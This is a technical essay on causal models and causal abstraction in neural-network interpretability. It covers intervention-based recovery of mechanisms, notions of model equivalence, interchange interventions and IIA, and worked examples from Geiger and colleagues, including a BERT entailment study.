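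In the paired circuit, the six variables other than B1 can be set in 2^6 = 64 ways, and the same is true for B2 and C. So 3 × 64 = 192 runs recover all three mechanisms and all six arrows, whereas sixteen runs recover only the function. In B1's 64 runs, for example, its value changes with A1 and A2 but never with A3, A4, B2 or C. The inputs' own mechanisms are placeholders, so they need no testing.

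The proof shows what is possible in principle, but the method quickly becomes impractical. Testing every variable in a model with 30 binary variables would take 30 × 2^29 runs, or about 16 billion. Researchers who have a network's weights don't need the method for its neurons. It also can't help them find variables like B1, because it starts from a list of variables.

It also fails when there are infinitely many variables, because a hard intervention, as Geiger and colleagues define it, fixes only finitely many of them. *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) gives an example of two distinct models that satisfy all the same statements about what would hold after an intervention, since they look alike on every finite group of variables.

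### What more limited experiments leave unknown

How much we can recover depends on which interventions we can perform and which variables we can observe. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) includes the set of permitted interventions in its definition of a model.

Computer scientists have studied circuits in which an experimenter can set any wire but read only the output. *Learning large-alphabet and analog circuits with value injection queries* (Angluin, Aspnes and colleagues, 2008) describes this as considerably more powerful than setting only the inputs and reading the output, but less powerful than reading every wire. One motivation is genetics, where researchers can switch genes off or make them overactive, although the genetic models the paper cites assume that experimenters can see the state of every gene.

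In the paired circuit, reading only the output, C, is enough. We can first find C's mechanism by holding all the other variables at each combination of values. Once we know that C compares B1 with B2, we can hold B2 at 1, which makes C equal to B1, and vary the inputs to see what B1 depends on.

This fails for a variable that has no effect on the output, such as the idle comparison of A1 with A2 in the circuit from Geiger, Harding and Icard. If we could read only C, we could not discover whether that variable compares A1 with A2, compares A3 with A4, or is always 0. In Angluin and colleagues' terms, the three circuits are behaviourally equivalent, because they have the same output under every experiment.

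A variable that does affect the output may also have different values that produce the same output. In the sum-valued circuit, where B1 is A1 + A2, setting B1 to 0 always gives the same C as setting it to 2. So if we measure only C in our experiments, we can't distinguish this circuit from one in which B1 is 2 when both inputs are 0, and 0 when both are 1.

Even when the output contains enough information, it can be hard to extract. Angluin and colleagues construct a circuit that shows this. In a version with people, several wires each hold a person's name, and a signal passes through a series of gates, one for each pair of these wires. Each gate lets the signal through if the two people know each other, and otherwise replaces it with a fixed value. The signal reaches the output only if everyone named knows everyone else. To learn its starting value from the output, an experimenter has to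 find a group of mutual acquaintances of the right size, and nobody knows a fast general method for doing that. Someone who could read the wire where the signal starts would learn the value in one run.

Setting internal wires helps distinguish circuits that compute the same function, and it also makes simpler circuits much easier to learn. *Learning a circuit by injecting values* (2006) gives an efficient method for learning circuits in which each gate has a limited number of inputs and the longest path grows only with the logarithm of the circuit's size. Angluin and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn such circuits from inputs and outputs alone, even if the learner chooses the inputs.

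Interchange interventions are limited in a different way, because they can insert only values that arise on some real input. This does not matter in the paired circuit, where every combination of B1 and B2 arises on some input. But suppose B1 could also take the value 2, which its mechanism never returns, and C responded to that value in some special way. A hard intervention could set B1 to 2 and reveal C's response, but an interchange intervention could not, because B1 is never 2 in any run it could copy from.

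We can distinguish the AND and OR models only if we copy B or B′ alone, or copy the two from different sources. If we copy both from the same source, they have the same value, so the models give the same output. Geiger and colleagues also define recursive interchange interventions, which copy values from runs that are themselves the result of an interchange intervention. For instance, a gate that outputs 1 only when B and B′ differ outputs 0 on every real input. We could make it output 1 by copying B alone, and then copy that 1 into another run.

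When comparing a network with an algorithm, there is good reason to intervene only with values that some input produces. A neuron can be set to any real number, but actual inputs might only produce values between 0 and 5. Setting it to a million would show something about the weights, but not about how the network handles any input it could receive. Geiger and colleagues match a network's internal values to an algorithm's by running both on the same inputs, so a value that never arises has no counterpart in the algorithm. The restriction means, however, that an algorithm could match a network on every interchange intervention while leaving the network's response to other values undetermined.

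### Is the full response just a larger function?

One objection is that a model's responses to interventions are also a set of input-output pairs, in which the inputs are interventions and the outputs are settings of all the variables. For the paired circuit, these pairs form a table with 2,187 rows. On this view, a model differs from the function it computes only in being a larger function.

*Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (2021) starts from the idea that a causal model built from equations "can be viewed as a function" from a context and an intervention to a set of outcomes, where the context gives the values of the factors outside the model. The paper defines a more general kind of model that keeps this function but drops the equations, so that it can represent other systems, including those with infinitely many variables. The outcomes no longer have to be solutions to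 equations, but if an intervention sets a variable to a value, the variable must have that value in the outcomes.

We should grant the objection. The recovery proof even strengthens it for acyclic models with finitely many variables and values, because the large table and the full set of mechanisms determine each other. So a causal model contains nothing that a large enough table would have to leave out.

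But few large tables come from causal models. Suppose there are only two variables, X and Y, each 0 or 1. There are nine interventions: leave both alone, hold one of them at 0 or 1 (four ways), or hold both (four ways). If each intervention has one outcome and held variables keep the values we give them, there are 4 × 2^4 = 64 possible tables of outcomes. Only 12 come from acyclic models: four in which neither variable affects the other, four in which X affects Y, and four in which Y affects X.

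One of the other 52 tables might have X and Y both at 0 when we leave them alone, but Y at 1 when we hold X at 0. No mechanism for Y could produce this, because X is 0 in both cases. Such a table breaks a rule that logicians call composition, under which holding a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing else. *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning* lists composition among a small set of rules that causal models obey. *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* (2011) reports that these rules are complete for models with exactly one solution under every intervention, meaning that they suffice to prove every statement about interventions that holds in all such models. Acyclic models need one more rule, which excludes loops of influence.

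The large table has this structure because each variable has its own mechanism, which we can change without changing the others. If we replace the equality gate at B2 with an AND gate, only one entry in B2's four-row table changes, because B2 is now 0 instead of 1 when A3 and A4 are both 0. In the large table, 324 of the 2,187 rows change. We could work out from the old table which rows these are, but only by first recovering the gates. The objector could add gate changes to the list of interventions and get a still larger function, but would need to know which gates there are to write that list.

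The assumption that the mechanisms are separate is also a claim about the device, and it could be false. If forcing B2 to 1 in a real circuit also disturbed the gate at B1, the paired circuit would be the wrong model of that device, even if the device had the right truth table. Hard interventions in a causal model never interfere with each other in this way. Geiger and colleagues point out that the order of interventions on two different variables does not matter, and that a second intervention on the same variable overrides the first.

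Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, treat a model's input-output behaviour as one of many queries the model can answer, some of which involve interventions. When they compare a detailed model with a simpler one, they distinguish agreement on such queries from the stronger requirement that the models agree mechanism by mechanism. If two models have the same variables and we match each variable with itself, the recovery proof shows that agreement on all hard interventions already implies agreement on the mechanisms. So the two requirements can differ only when the models have different variables or when we match their variables in some other way.

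The objection also takes the choice of variables for granted, since we can't list the rows of the large table without it. In the circuit with the idle comparison, we call that comparison D1 and the variable that computes the answer D2. In the paired circuit, we can hold B1 at 0 with a single hard intervention. To get the same effect in the circuit with D1 and D2, we have to hold D1 at 0 and also replace D2's mechanism with a gate that outputs 1 when A3 and A4 differ. Each circuit has seven binary variables and a large table of 2,187 rows, but the rows for the intermediate variables describe different operations.

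## When two causal models count as the same

The paired circuit and the circuit with D1 and D2 can count as two models or as one model in two notations, depending on what we require to match. The requirements below run from loose to strict. Each row gives a pair of circuits that meets one requirement but fails the next.

| What has to match | A pair that matches | Why it fails the next requirement |
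|---|---|---|
| The function | The paired circuit and the rewired one, which compares A1 with A3 and A2 with A4 | Copying B1 from another run can give different outputs |
| The output after every interchange intervention | The paired circuit and the sum-valued one, where B1 is A1 + A2 and B2 is A3 + A4 | B1 has two possible values in one and three in the other |
| The whole model, apart from the names and value labels of intermediate variables | The paired circuit and one with XOR gates at B1 and B2 | B1 = 1 means a match in one and a mismatch in the other, so the models are not identical |

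The sum-valued circuit meets the second requirement because copying its B1 from a source has the same effect on C as copying A1 and A2, just as in the paired circuit. In the last pair, the XOR gates output 1 when their inputs differ. This reverses both B1 and B2, so C can keep its equality gate.

We can rename variables and relabel their values inside a circuit, but not at its inputs or output. In the two models where B and B′ both copy A, swapping 0 and 1 at all four variables turns the AND gate at C into an OR gate. This would make the two models count as the same, although they respond differently when we change B alone. Swapping the names of A2 and A3 also turns the paired circuit into the rewired one. The inputs and the output connect the circuit to everything outside it, so we aren't free to change what their names and values mean.

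The second requirement also depends on which interventions we include. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) give each intervention a score that grows with the number of variables it moves away from their observed values. Two models are equivalent up to a given limit if they agree on every permitted intervention that scores within it. For example, suppose B, B′ and B″ all copy A, and C is 1 in the first model when all three copies are 1, and in the second when at least two are. In a run where A is 0, changing one copy leaves C at 0 in both models, but changing two makes C 1 in the second model only. If experimenters can set the copies but not A, the models are equivalent at a limit of 1 and different at a limit of 2. Raising the limit can split groups of equivalent models but can't merge them.

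Khanzadeh and colleagues use this idea to decide when to stop experimenting. Their method starts with a list of candidate models, runs an intervention for which the candidates predict different results, discards those that predicted wrongly, and stops when no feasible intervention separates the rest. They tried it on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink tracked the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited one digit, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based answer 26 per cent of the time, as often as colour-based answers would. The method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image. Its guarantee holds only if the true model is on the list. When a network bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on, guarantees about that unit could be wrong without any sign of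 it, and twenty further random interventions refuted 69 per cent of them.

### Models learned from data

Statisticians often have no data from interventions, only data on how often different combinations of values occur. In *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, Verma and Pearl (1990) call two graphs equivalent if, with suitable parameters, each can fit every probability distribution that the other can. This is usually called Markov equivalence.

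Consider the graph a → b → c. Its parameters are the probability of a, the probability of b given a, and the probability of c given b. If we reverse the first arrow to get a ← b → c, we need the probability of b and the probability of a given b instead. But

P(a) P(b | a) = P(a, b) = P(b) P(a | b),

so we can calculate either set of numbers from the other. The same is true of a ← b ← c. In all three graphs, a and c are independent once we know b. The graph a → b ← c is different, because there a and c are independent to begin with and usually become dependent once we know b.

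Verma and Pearl show that two graphs without loops are equivalent exactly when they link the same variables, ignoring direction, and have the same places where arrows from two variables not linked to each other meet at a third. Passive observation can't distinguish equivalent models, but experiments that intervene on variables can, although Verma and Pearl introduce the idea by saying that no experiment could. If we set b ourselves, c can change but a can't in a → b → c, whereas a can change but c can't in a ← b ← c.

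For models with random noise, *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (2016) states that counterfactual equivalence implies interventional equivalence, which implies observational equivalence. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection* (2024) adds that each kind of equivalence is strictly stronger than the next.

The first two can differ when a model has hidden randomness. Let X be a fair coin toss and E a hidden one. In one model Y copies E, and in another Y is 1 when X equals E and 0 otherwise. Whatever we set X to, Y is 1 half the time in both models, so no intervention distinguishes them statistically. Now suppose that in one particular run X was 0 and Y was 1. Had X been 1, Y would still have been 1 in the first model but would have been 0 in the second. The circuits have no hidden coins, so this difference does not arise. We can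 find out what would have happened on the same input by running the circuit on it again with the change made.

No other graph on these seven variables is Markov equivalent to the paired circuit's graph, because each of its six arrows points into a gate whose two inputs have no arrow between them. The paired circuit is therefore not equivalent to the rewired circuit. But replacing the gate at C with an AND gate doesn't change the graph, so two circuits with different functions count as equivalent.

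We could not find the graph from data either. Verma and Pearl's procedure links two variables unless they are independent, either outright or once we know some of the others. If the four inputs are fair coin tosses, knowing A1 does not help us predict B1, because A2 is as likely to match A1 as not. All 21 pairs among the seven variables are independent, so the procedure finds no links. Verma and Pearl assume that such coincidences do not occur, and cite a result that they are extremely rare under reasonable assumptions, but they are hard to avoid in a deterministic circuit. Even with biased coins, A1 and A2 together determine B1, so once we know A1 and A2, learning B1 adds no information about C, and the procedure leaves out the arrow from B1 to C.

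### Models with different variables

Beckers (2021), in *Equivalent Causal Models*, considers Markov equivalence suitable for learning a model from limited data, but not for comparing two fully specified models with different variables, since it requires both models to have the same variables. Even then, equivalent models may match only partly in which variables affect which, and may have entirely different mechanisms.

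Beckers wants two models to count as equivalent when they agree on all the essential causal information about the variables they share. If E copies C in one model, while in another D copies C and E copies D, the models should be equivalent with respect to C and E. The number of steps between C and E is not essential, since one can always add another. By the same reasoning, two NOT gates between B1 and C should make no difference to the paired circuit.

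His definition has a functional part and a structural part. The functional part compares which settings of the shared variables are sufficient for which others. A setting is directly sufficient for a result if it guarantees that result whatever values we give the other variables. It is sufficient if a chain of such guarantees leads to the result. In the paired circuit, A1 = A2 = 1 is sufficient for B1 = 1, but not for any value of C.

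The computer scientist Joseph Halpern had proposed a weaker test for the case where one model extends another, which requires only that the two agree on every intervention on the smaller model's variables. A lamp with a mains supply and a backup illustrates a simplified version of Beckers's objection. In the smaller model, the lamp is on if the mains or the backup is on. The larger model adds a relay that connects the backup only when the mains is off, and the lamp is on if the mains or the relay is on. No intervention on the mains, the backup or the lamp distinguishes these models. But when both supplies are on, they have equal roles in the smaller model, while in the larger one only the mains powers the lamp. The backup is also enough to light the lamp in the smaller model but not in the larger one, because the relay could be stuck open.

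Someone who cares only about the three shared variables could reasonably accept Halpern's test as sufficient. Beckers's stricter test depends on the effect of intervening on a relay that one of the models leaves out. He defends it with the intuition that the backup's role has changed, but does not claim to settle the question.

The structural part of the definition is necessary because two models can have the same sufficiency relations but differ in which variables affect which. Suppose X and Y both copy Z in one model. In a second model, X and W both copy Z, and Y is 1 if Z is 1 or if W and X are both 1. The same settings of X, Y and Z are sufficient for the same results in both models, but X can affect Y only in the second, where changing X changes Y if we hold W at 1 and Z at 0. Beckers therefore requires the shared variables to have the same ancestors (parents, parents of parents and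 so on), both in general and in each particular situation. The comparison covers individual values and sets of variables as well as single arrows.

Two models with exactly the same variables are equivalent in Beckers's sense only if they are identical. So if we treat B1 as the same variable in both, the paired circuit and the version with XOR gates are not equivalent. Beckers leaves comparisons in which the variables are recoded for future work.

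### Recoding the circuit with D1 and D2

Such a recoding, or translation, can change the number of variables as well as relabel their values. A number from 0 to 999, for instance, could be one variable or three, one for each digit. Geiger and colleagues point out that changing one digit is not a hard intervention on the whole number, because the result depends on what the other digits would have been. It is a hard intervention if each digit is its own variable.

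More generally, let τ be a one-to-one map from the settings of a model's variables to the settings of a new list of variables, and let F be the rule that applies all the old mechanisms at once. The mechanism of a new variable X* is then

F_X*(v*) = the X* part of τ(F(τ⁻¹(v*))).

We translate a new setting v* back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, translate the result forward, and read off the value of X*. Geiger and colleagues regard the old and new models as equivalent descriptions of the same causal setup.

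The circuit with D1 and D2 tests how far we are willing to accept this. Geiger, Harding and Icard call it M*. D1, the comparison of A1 with A2, has no effect on C, which copies D2. Nevertheless, the recoding

B1 = D1, B2 = [D1 = D2]

turns M* into the paired circuit. It loses no information, because we can recover D2 as [B1 = B2].

To check this, write p for [A1 = A2] and q for [A3 = A4]. In M*, D1 is p and D2 is [p = q], so B1 is p, and B2 is 1 exactly when p equals [p = q]. If p is 1, [p = q] is the same as q, so B2 is q. If p is 0, [p = q] is the opposite of q, which is 0 exactly when q is 1, so B2 is again q. C copies D2, which is [B1 = B2] in the new variables. B1, B2 and C therefore have the same mechanisms as in the paired circuit.

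To translate an intervention on B1 into M*, we must fix B1 while leaving B2 at q. If we set B1 to 1, then D1 is 1 and D2 must satisfy [1 = D2] = q, so D2 is q. If we set B1 to 0, then D1 is 0 and D2 must satisfy [0 = D2] = q, so D2 is the opposite of q. Interventions on B2 translate in the same way.

| Operation on the paired circuit | D1 in M* | D2 in M*, which C copies |
|---|---|---|
| None | [A1 = A2] | the whole four-input function |
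| Set B1 to 1 | 1 | [A3 = A4] |
| Set B1 to 0 | 0 | [A3 ≠ A4] |
| Set B2 to 1 | [A1 = A2] | [A1 = A2] |
| Set B2 to 0 | [A1 = A2] | [A1 ≠ A2] |
| Set B1 to 1 and B2 to 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last row shows that the replacement for D2 depends on which operations we have already performed. Setting B1 to 1 normally makes D2 compute [A3 = A4], but if we have already set B2 to 0, D2 becomes the constant 0. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this dependence lets us perform the two operations in either order with the same result.

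There are 24 ways to recode the four combinations of B1 and B2 as two new binary variables. Eight only change names and labels. In the other sixteen, one new variable is the final answer or its opposite, and the other is one of the two comparisons or its opposite. So, apart from names and labels, the circuit has only three versions: one with both comparisons, one with the first comparison and the answer, and one with the second comparison and the answer.

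The rewired circuit isn't among them. In the paired circuit, B1 and B2 are both 1 on the inputs (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,1,1), but in the rewired circuit they are both 0 on the first input and both 1 on the second. No recoding of B1 and B2 alone can produce that difference.

Sameness under translation therefore does not fit neatly into the order from loose to strict. The paired circuit and M* are the same under translation, but interchange interventions distinguish them if we pair B1 with D1. The paired circuit and the sum-valued one, which has more possible settings, are different under translation, but interchange interventions do not distinguish them.

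### Particles and places

Wentworth's *Definitions of Causal Abstraction* has a less contrived example from physics, which compares two descriptions of a fluid. One tracks the position and momentum of each particle, and the other tracks the mass and momentum at each location. They contain the same information, at least if we don't care which of two identical particles is which, but their graphs are very different.

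For example, a row of 1,000 cells might contain 100 particles. Each particle moves at most one cell per step, and only particles in the same cell can collide. In the particle description, a particle's next state can depend on any of the 100 particles, since any of them might be in its cell, so it has 100 parents. In the location description, the next contents of a cell away from the ends depend only on that cell and its two neighbours, so it has three parents. The interactions are local in both descriptions, but in the particle description the values of the variables determine which particles meet, so a fixed graph has to include an arrow for every possible meeting.

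Wentworth originally used the fluid as a counterexample to a conjecture about when one causal model is a simplified version of another. He later withdrew it as a counterexample because it did not meet the relevant definition. The replacement is more artificial but has the same feature. It contains a set of variables in shuffled order, and the shuffle is itself a variable, so its value determines which variable matches which in the simpler model.

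### Are some variables privileged?

On one view, a system has a causal structure only relative to a choice of variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard say we can divide the same system into different variables depending on which operations we treat as basic. They are inclined to accept that M* implements the algorithm of the paired circuit. For every question about what would happen if B1 or B2 were different, some operation on M* produces the answer, and these operations combine as neatly as hard interventions do. If causal explanation is a matter of control and of answering such questions, it is hard to see what more M* would need to implement the algorithm.

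They acknowledge a strong intuition that M* doesn't really work this way, but attribute it to what makes a good explanation. Suppose a child can judge whether two shapes match, whether two facial expressions match, and whether the two judgements agree. If the child follows the paired circuit's algorithm, we would expect them to do equally well when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces, provided they can tell the arrows apart. The comparison at B2 can take the new inputs, and the last step stays the same. A child who worked like M* would have no separate judgement about the second pair to reuse. The two descriptions are equally good for a single fixed task, but they differ in how well they predict behaviour on new tasks.

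The opposing view is that some variables are privileged because simple operations can set them. *Phenomenological Causality* (Janzing and Mejia, 2022) makes this view precise. We normally decide whether an action is an intervention on X by asking whether it affects everything else only through X, which already assumes a causal model. Janzing and Mejia avoid this circularity by starting with a set of elementary actions and defining the causal structure so that each action changes only one mechanism. Suppose M* is a physical circuit and an engineer clamps the wire D1. This changes one mechanism in the D description but two in the B description, where holding D1 at 1 means holding B1 at 1 and making B2 compute the whole four-input function, so that C stays the same. By Janzing and Mejia's criterion, the D description is the right one for this engineer.

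*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) points out a drawback of this definition, using a case with a treatment, an outcome and a confounder (a background factor that influences both). If no available action changes the mechanism of the outcome or of the confounder, the graph is not valid under the definition. For the paired circuit, this would mean that an experimenter who can set only the inputs has no valid graph of the gates, even if the gates exist.

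Simplicity alone can't settle the dispute, because operations that are simple in one circuit are complicated in the other. Faults in physical circuits give better evidence. If the wire D1 sticks at 0 in M*, the output stays correct on all sixteen inputs, whereas if B1 sticks at 0 in the paired circuit, the output is wrong on eight. A defender of the relative view can still describe the fault in M* in terms of B1 and B2, but only as two changes that happen to cancel at C. Since nobody chose where the wire would stick, it seems more natural to say that the device has a part corresponding to D1 and none corresponding to B2.

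This argument works for a circuit because its wires can fail separately. It is weaker for a fluid, where we can remove a particle or heat a region, each of which is simple in a different description. A neural network running on a computer has separate neurons, but software can change a combination of neurons as easily as one, so ease of manipulation does not single out the neurons as its variables. The relative view also needs some restriction, because if we allow any recoding, almost any network can count as having almost any structure.

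## Testing whether a network has the structure of an algorithm

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a network works like a proposed algorithm, such as the paired circuit. It limits how freely we can recode the network, because each variable in the algorithm must correspond to its own group of neurons, and the algorithm and the network must respond to interventions in the same way.

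### The condition

We first have to say which neurons play the part of B1, B2 and the other variables, and what their activations stand for. Geiger and colleagues call these two choices an alignment. The test has four steps:

1. Assign a group of neurons to each variable of the algorithm. Groups can't overlap, and we ignore any neurons left over.
2. For each group, choose a map from the neurons' activations to the variable's values. Every value must come from at least one pattern of activations, but some patterns may have no value.
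3. Set the neurons in one or more groups to chosen activations, and set the corresponding variables of the algorithm to the values that the maps give.
4. Run both models, translate the network's state into the algorithm's variables, and compare.

Let N be the network, i an intervention on it, and N_i the network after that intervention. Let H be the algorithm and ω(i) the corresponding intervention on it. Finally, let τ be the function that applies all the maps at once to a complete state of the network. The condition is

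τ(solution of N_i) = solution of H_ω(i).

We can intervene on the network N, run it and translate the resulting state into a state of the algorithm H. We can also translate the intervention first and then run H. If both procedures give the same state of H for every intervention on N that has a counterpart in H, then H is a causal abstraction of N under the alignment. Setting the inputs is an intervention, so the two models must then also compute the same function.

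The paired circuit is an abstraction of the sum-valued circuit, in which B1 is A1 + A2, because merging values in the sum-valued circuit produces the paired one. The reverse is not true, because merging can't turn a variable with two values into one with three.

The algorithm can also have far fewer arrows than the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues count this as an advantage in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), because it lets them find structures far simpler than the network's own graph. For instance, the neurons that stand for B1 may respond slightly to A3, as long as the response never turns a match into a mismatch and affects later variables only in ways the algorithm predicts.

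In practice, researchers choose only the groups, and get the maps for the intermediate variables by running both models on the same inputs. The alignment can fail before anyone intervenes, if two inputs produce the same activations in B1's group but different values of B1.

### A network built by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard chose the weights of their thirteen-neuron network so that the paired circuit would be an abstraction of it. It has four inputs x1 to x4, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output Y. If we call the neurons of the first hidden layer H1 to H4 and those of the second G1 to G4, the mechanisms are

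- H1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and H2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- H3 = ReLU(x3 − x4) and H4 = ReLU(x4 − x3)
- G1 = ReLU(H1 + H2 − H3 − H4) and G2 = ReLU(H3 + H4 − H1 − H2)
- G3 = ReLU(H1 + H2) and G4 = ReLU(H3 + H4)
- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99 G3 − 0.99 G4).

H1 and H2 are both 0 when x1 and x2 are equal; otherwise, one is 1 and the other is 0. So H1 and H2 together stand for B1, with B1 = [H1 = H2], and H3 and H4 stand for B2 in the same way. The inputs stand for A1 to A4, and the output Y stands for C, with C = 1 if Y is 0 and C = 0 if Y is positive. No variable of the algorithm corresponds to G1 to G4.

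Take (0,0,0,1) as the base and (0,1,0,0) as the source, and copy H1 and H2 from the source into the base.

| | Base | Source | Base with H1 and H2 copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, H2 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| H3, H4 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| G1, G2, G3, G4 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| Y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| C according to the network | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B1, B2, C in the algorithm | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |

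The base has one matching pair, so its output is 0. Copying B1 from the source turns that match into a mismatch. With no matching pairs, the algorithm predicts an output of 1, which is what the network gives.

With such a small network we can check every case by algebra. Let p be H1 + H2 and q be H3 + H4. Then

Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

On any input, p and q are each 0 or 1, and they still are when we copy either group from another input. If p and q are both 0, Y is 0. If they are both 1, the expression in brackets is −1.98, so Y is again 0. If they differ, Y is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. The network therefore agrees with the algorithm on every interchange intervention.

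The network does not agree with the algorithm on every hard intervention. Suppose we set both H1 and H2 to 1 on an input where H3 and H4 are 0. The two neurons are equal, so the formula for B1 gives 1, and the algorithm gives C = 1. But p is now 2, so Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the network's answer is 0. No input could make both H1 and H2 equal 1, since x1 would have to be both larger and smaller than x2. The abstraction holds only if we assign no value to such patterns, and Geiger, Harding and Icard note that this kind of abstraction allows only interventions constrained by what happens on real inputs.

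The same network also shows how a hypothesis can fail. In the rewired circuit, B1 compares A1 with A3. The inputs (0,0,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) leave every hidden neuron at 0, but the rewired B1 is 1 on the first input and 0 on the second. The first layer has discarded the difference between these inputs, so no group of hidden neurons can represent the rewired B1, however we map their activations.

With binary inputs, G3 and G4 are unnecessary, since |p − q| alone would be 0 in the right cases. They become useful when mismatches can differ in size. For example, if p is 1 and q is 3, neither pair matches, so the answer should be 1. But |p − q| is 2, and only subtracting 0.99 × 4 brings Y down to 0.

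Geiger and colleagues use the same design for the version with triangles, squares and pentagons, where two random numbers encode each shape. That network has eight input neurons, 24 hidden neurons and two outputs. The algorithm has 81 inputs, so the full set of tests consists of

- 81 runs that set only the inputs;
- 81² = 6,561 interventions that copy one comparison, one for each choice of base and source;
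- 81³ = 531,441 interventions that copy both comparisons, each from its own source.

Geiger and colleagues checked by computer that the condition holds for all of them.

They also show that every alignment breaks down into marginalization and value merge, both described above, and variable merge, which combines several variables into one. To get from the thirteen-neuron network to the paired circuit, we marginalize G1 to G4, merge H1 with H2 and H3 with H4, and then merge the values (0,1) and (1,0) into a single value that represents a mismatch.

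### Measuring partial agreement

A network that has learned its weights from data will rarely satisfy the condition exactly. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which is the share of interchange interventions after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. As a formula,

IIA = E[1 if the output of N_i, translated by τ, equals the output of H_ω(i), and 0 otherwise],

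where E is the average over interventions i drawn from some chosen distribution. The score ignores the other variables, although the exact condition requires them to match too.

If the base and the source are always the same input, copying changes nothing, so IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

Ordinary tests of behaviour also test causal abstraction, but the abstraction has only two variables, one for all the inputs and one for all the outputs. Geiger and colleagues point out that such a model can represent any input-output behaviour.

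A score of 50 per cent may mean very little. Suppose we test the paired circuit by copying B1, but the neurons we chose have no effect on the output, so the network always gives its original answer. In half of the 256 pairs of inputs, B1 has the same value in the base and the source, so the algorithm's answer doesn't change and we count these pairs as successes. A network built as the rewired circuit would also score 50 per cent if we copied its own B1, even though it gives the correct output for every input.

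Trained networks can have this problem too. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab reports a 2022 study in which models had perfect behavioural accuracy but imperfect IIA. The post warns that ordinary tests would miss this, and that it could matter when such a model is given unfamiliar inputs.

The same study also used interchange interventions to train networks. Suppose a network should add three numbers, and we want one hidden state to hold the sum of the first two. We train the network to answer 9 for the input (1, 3, 5). We also run it on (4, 5, 6), where the first two numbers add up to 9, copy the hidden state from that run into the run on (1, 3, 5), and train the network to answer 9 + 5 = 14. Researchers can use this method to give a network the structure they want, as long as they can still train it. In a finished network, they have to find out where the algorithm's variables are, if it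 has them at all.

### A test on language

Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried this on networks that classify whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences came from templates with many quantifiers, negations and modifiers. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread".

One of the two networks compared started from BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of English text. The other was a bidirectional LSTM, a simpler kind of network, trained from scratch. On new sentences, the BERT-based network was right 88.5 per cent of the time and the LSTM 46.3 per cent. Without its earlier training on English, the BERT-based network reached only about 49 per cent.

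The algorithm that labelled the sentences compares them phrase by phrase. It works out how the two object nouns are related, combines this with the relation between their adjectives, and continues up to the whole sentence. Geiger, Lu and colleagues did not test this whole structure at once. They made thirteen simplified algorithms, each with a single intermediate variable for the relation between one pair of phrases. For each algorithm they tried dozens of places in BERT where the variable might be. (BERT has twelve layers and a vector of activations for every word in each layer, so they could not try every possible place.)

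At each place, they ran interchange interventions on all million ordered pairs from a sample of 1,000 examples that the network had labelled correctly. They replaced IIA with the largest subset of examples in which every swap, in both directions, produced the output the algorithm predicts. They also required at least one swap in the subset to change the algorithm's output, since otherwise a place with no effect could pass.

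The best result was for the relation between the object noun phrases, such as "odd idea" and "idea". The algorithm held on 383 of the 1,000 examples when this relation was located in BERT's fourth layer, in the vector for the first sentence's object adjective. For the other twelve variables, it held on between 5.5 and 21.4 per cent of the examples. For the LSTM, it held on at most 2.5 per cent for any variable, and on 0.7 per cent for the object noun phrases.

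A subset of 383 examples is impressively large. If failures were scattered at random, a network that passed 90 per cent of its swaps would have a largest subset of only about 36, because every pair has to pass in both directions. But the subset needs to include only one swap that changes the output, which is a weak requirement for its size, and it was not chosen in advance. The result shows that BERT followed part of the proposed structure on some sentences, and the study claims only partial success.

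The evidence about which words the variable combines is mixed. Geiger, Lu and colleagues tried 22 alternative algorithms whose intermediate variable left out one or two of the four object words or included an extra word. None did better than the original. The worst reached 8.8 per cent, but the best, which added the subject noun of the first sentence, reached 37.2 per cent, 11 examples short of the original.

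Geiger, Lu and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's activations. The probes could recover the relation between the object noun phrases in nearly every place they examined, but swaps worked in only a few. To show how this can happen, they built a network with three hidden neurons that adds three numbers. The first neuron holds the sum of the first two numbers and the third holds the last number, so a probe would recover both perfectly. But the output uses only the second neuron, which adds all three numbers by itself.

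### Learning where the variables are

The 2021 study used a manual search and could swap only whole vectors of activations. Searching over all groups of neurons is infeasible because there are 3^512, or about 10^244, ways to assign the neurons in a 512-neuron layer to B1, B2 or neither.

The variables may also not correspond to groups of neurons in the first place. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that computes X1 AND X2. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees:

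Y1 = 0.94 X1 + 0.34 X2

Y2 = −0.34 X1 + 0.94 X2.

The output is 1 if the weighted sum 1.28 Y1 + 0.60 Y2, which equals X1 + X2 up to rounding, is 2. Let the base be (0,1) and the source (1,0). If the model stores X1 and X2 as separate variables, copying X1 from the source should give (1,1) and an output of 1. But copying the neuron Y1 makes both neurons 0.94, so the weighted sum is about 1.77 and the output stays at 0.

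The swap works if we undo the rotation first. In the rotated coordinates, the base is (0,1) and the source is (1,0). We copy the source's first coordinate into the base to get (1,1). Rotating back gives Y1 = 1.28 and Y2 = 0.60, and the output is 1. This procedure is an interchange intervention on a translation of the model.

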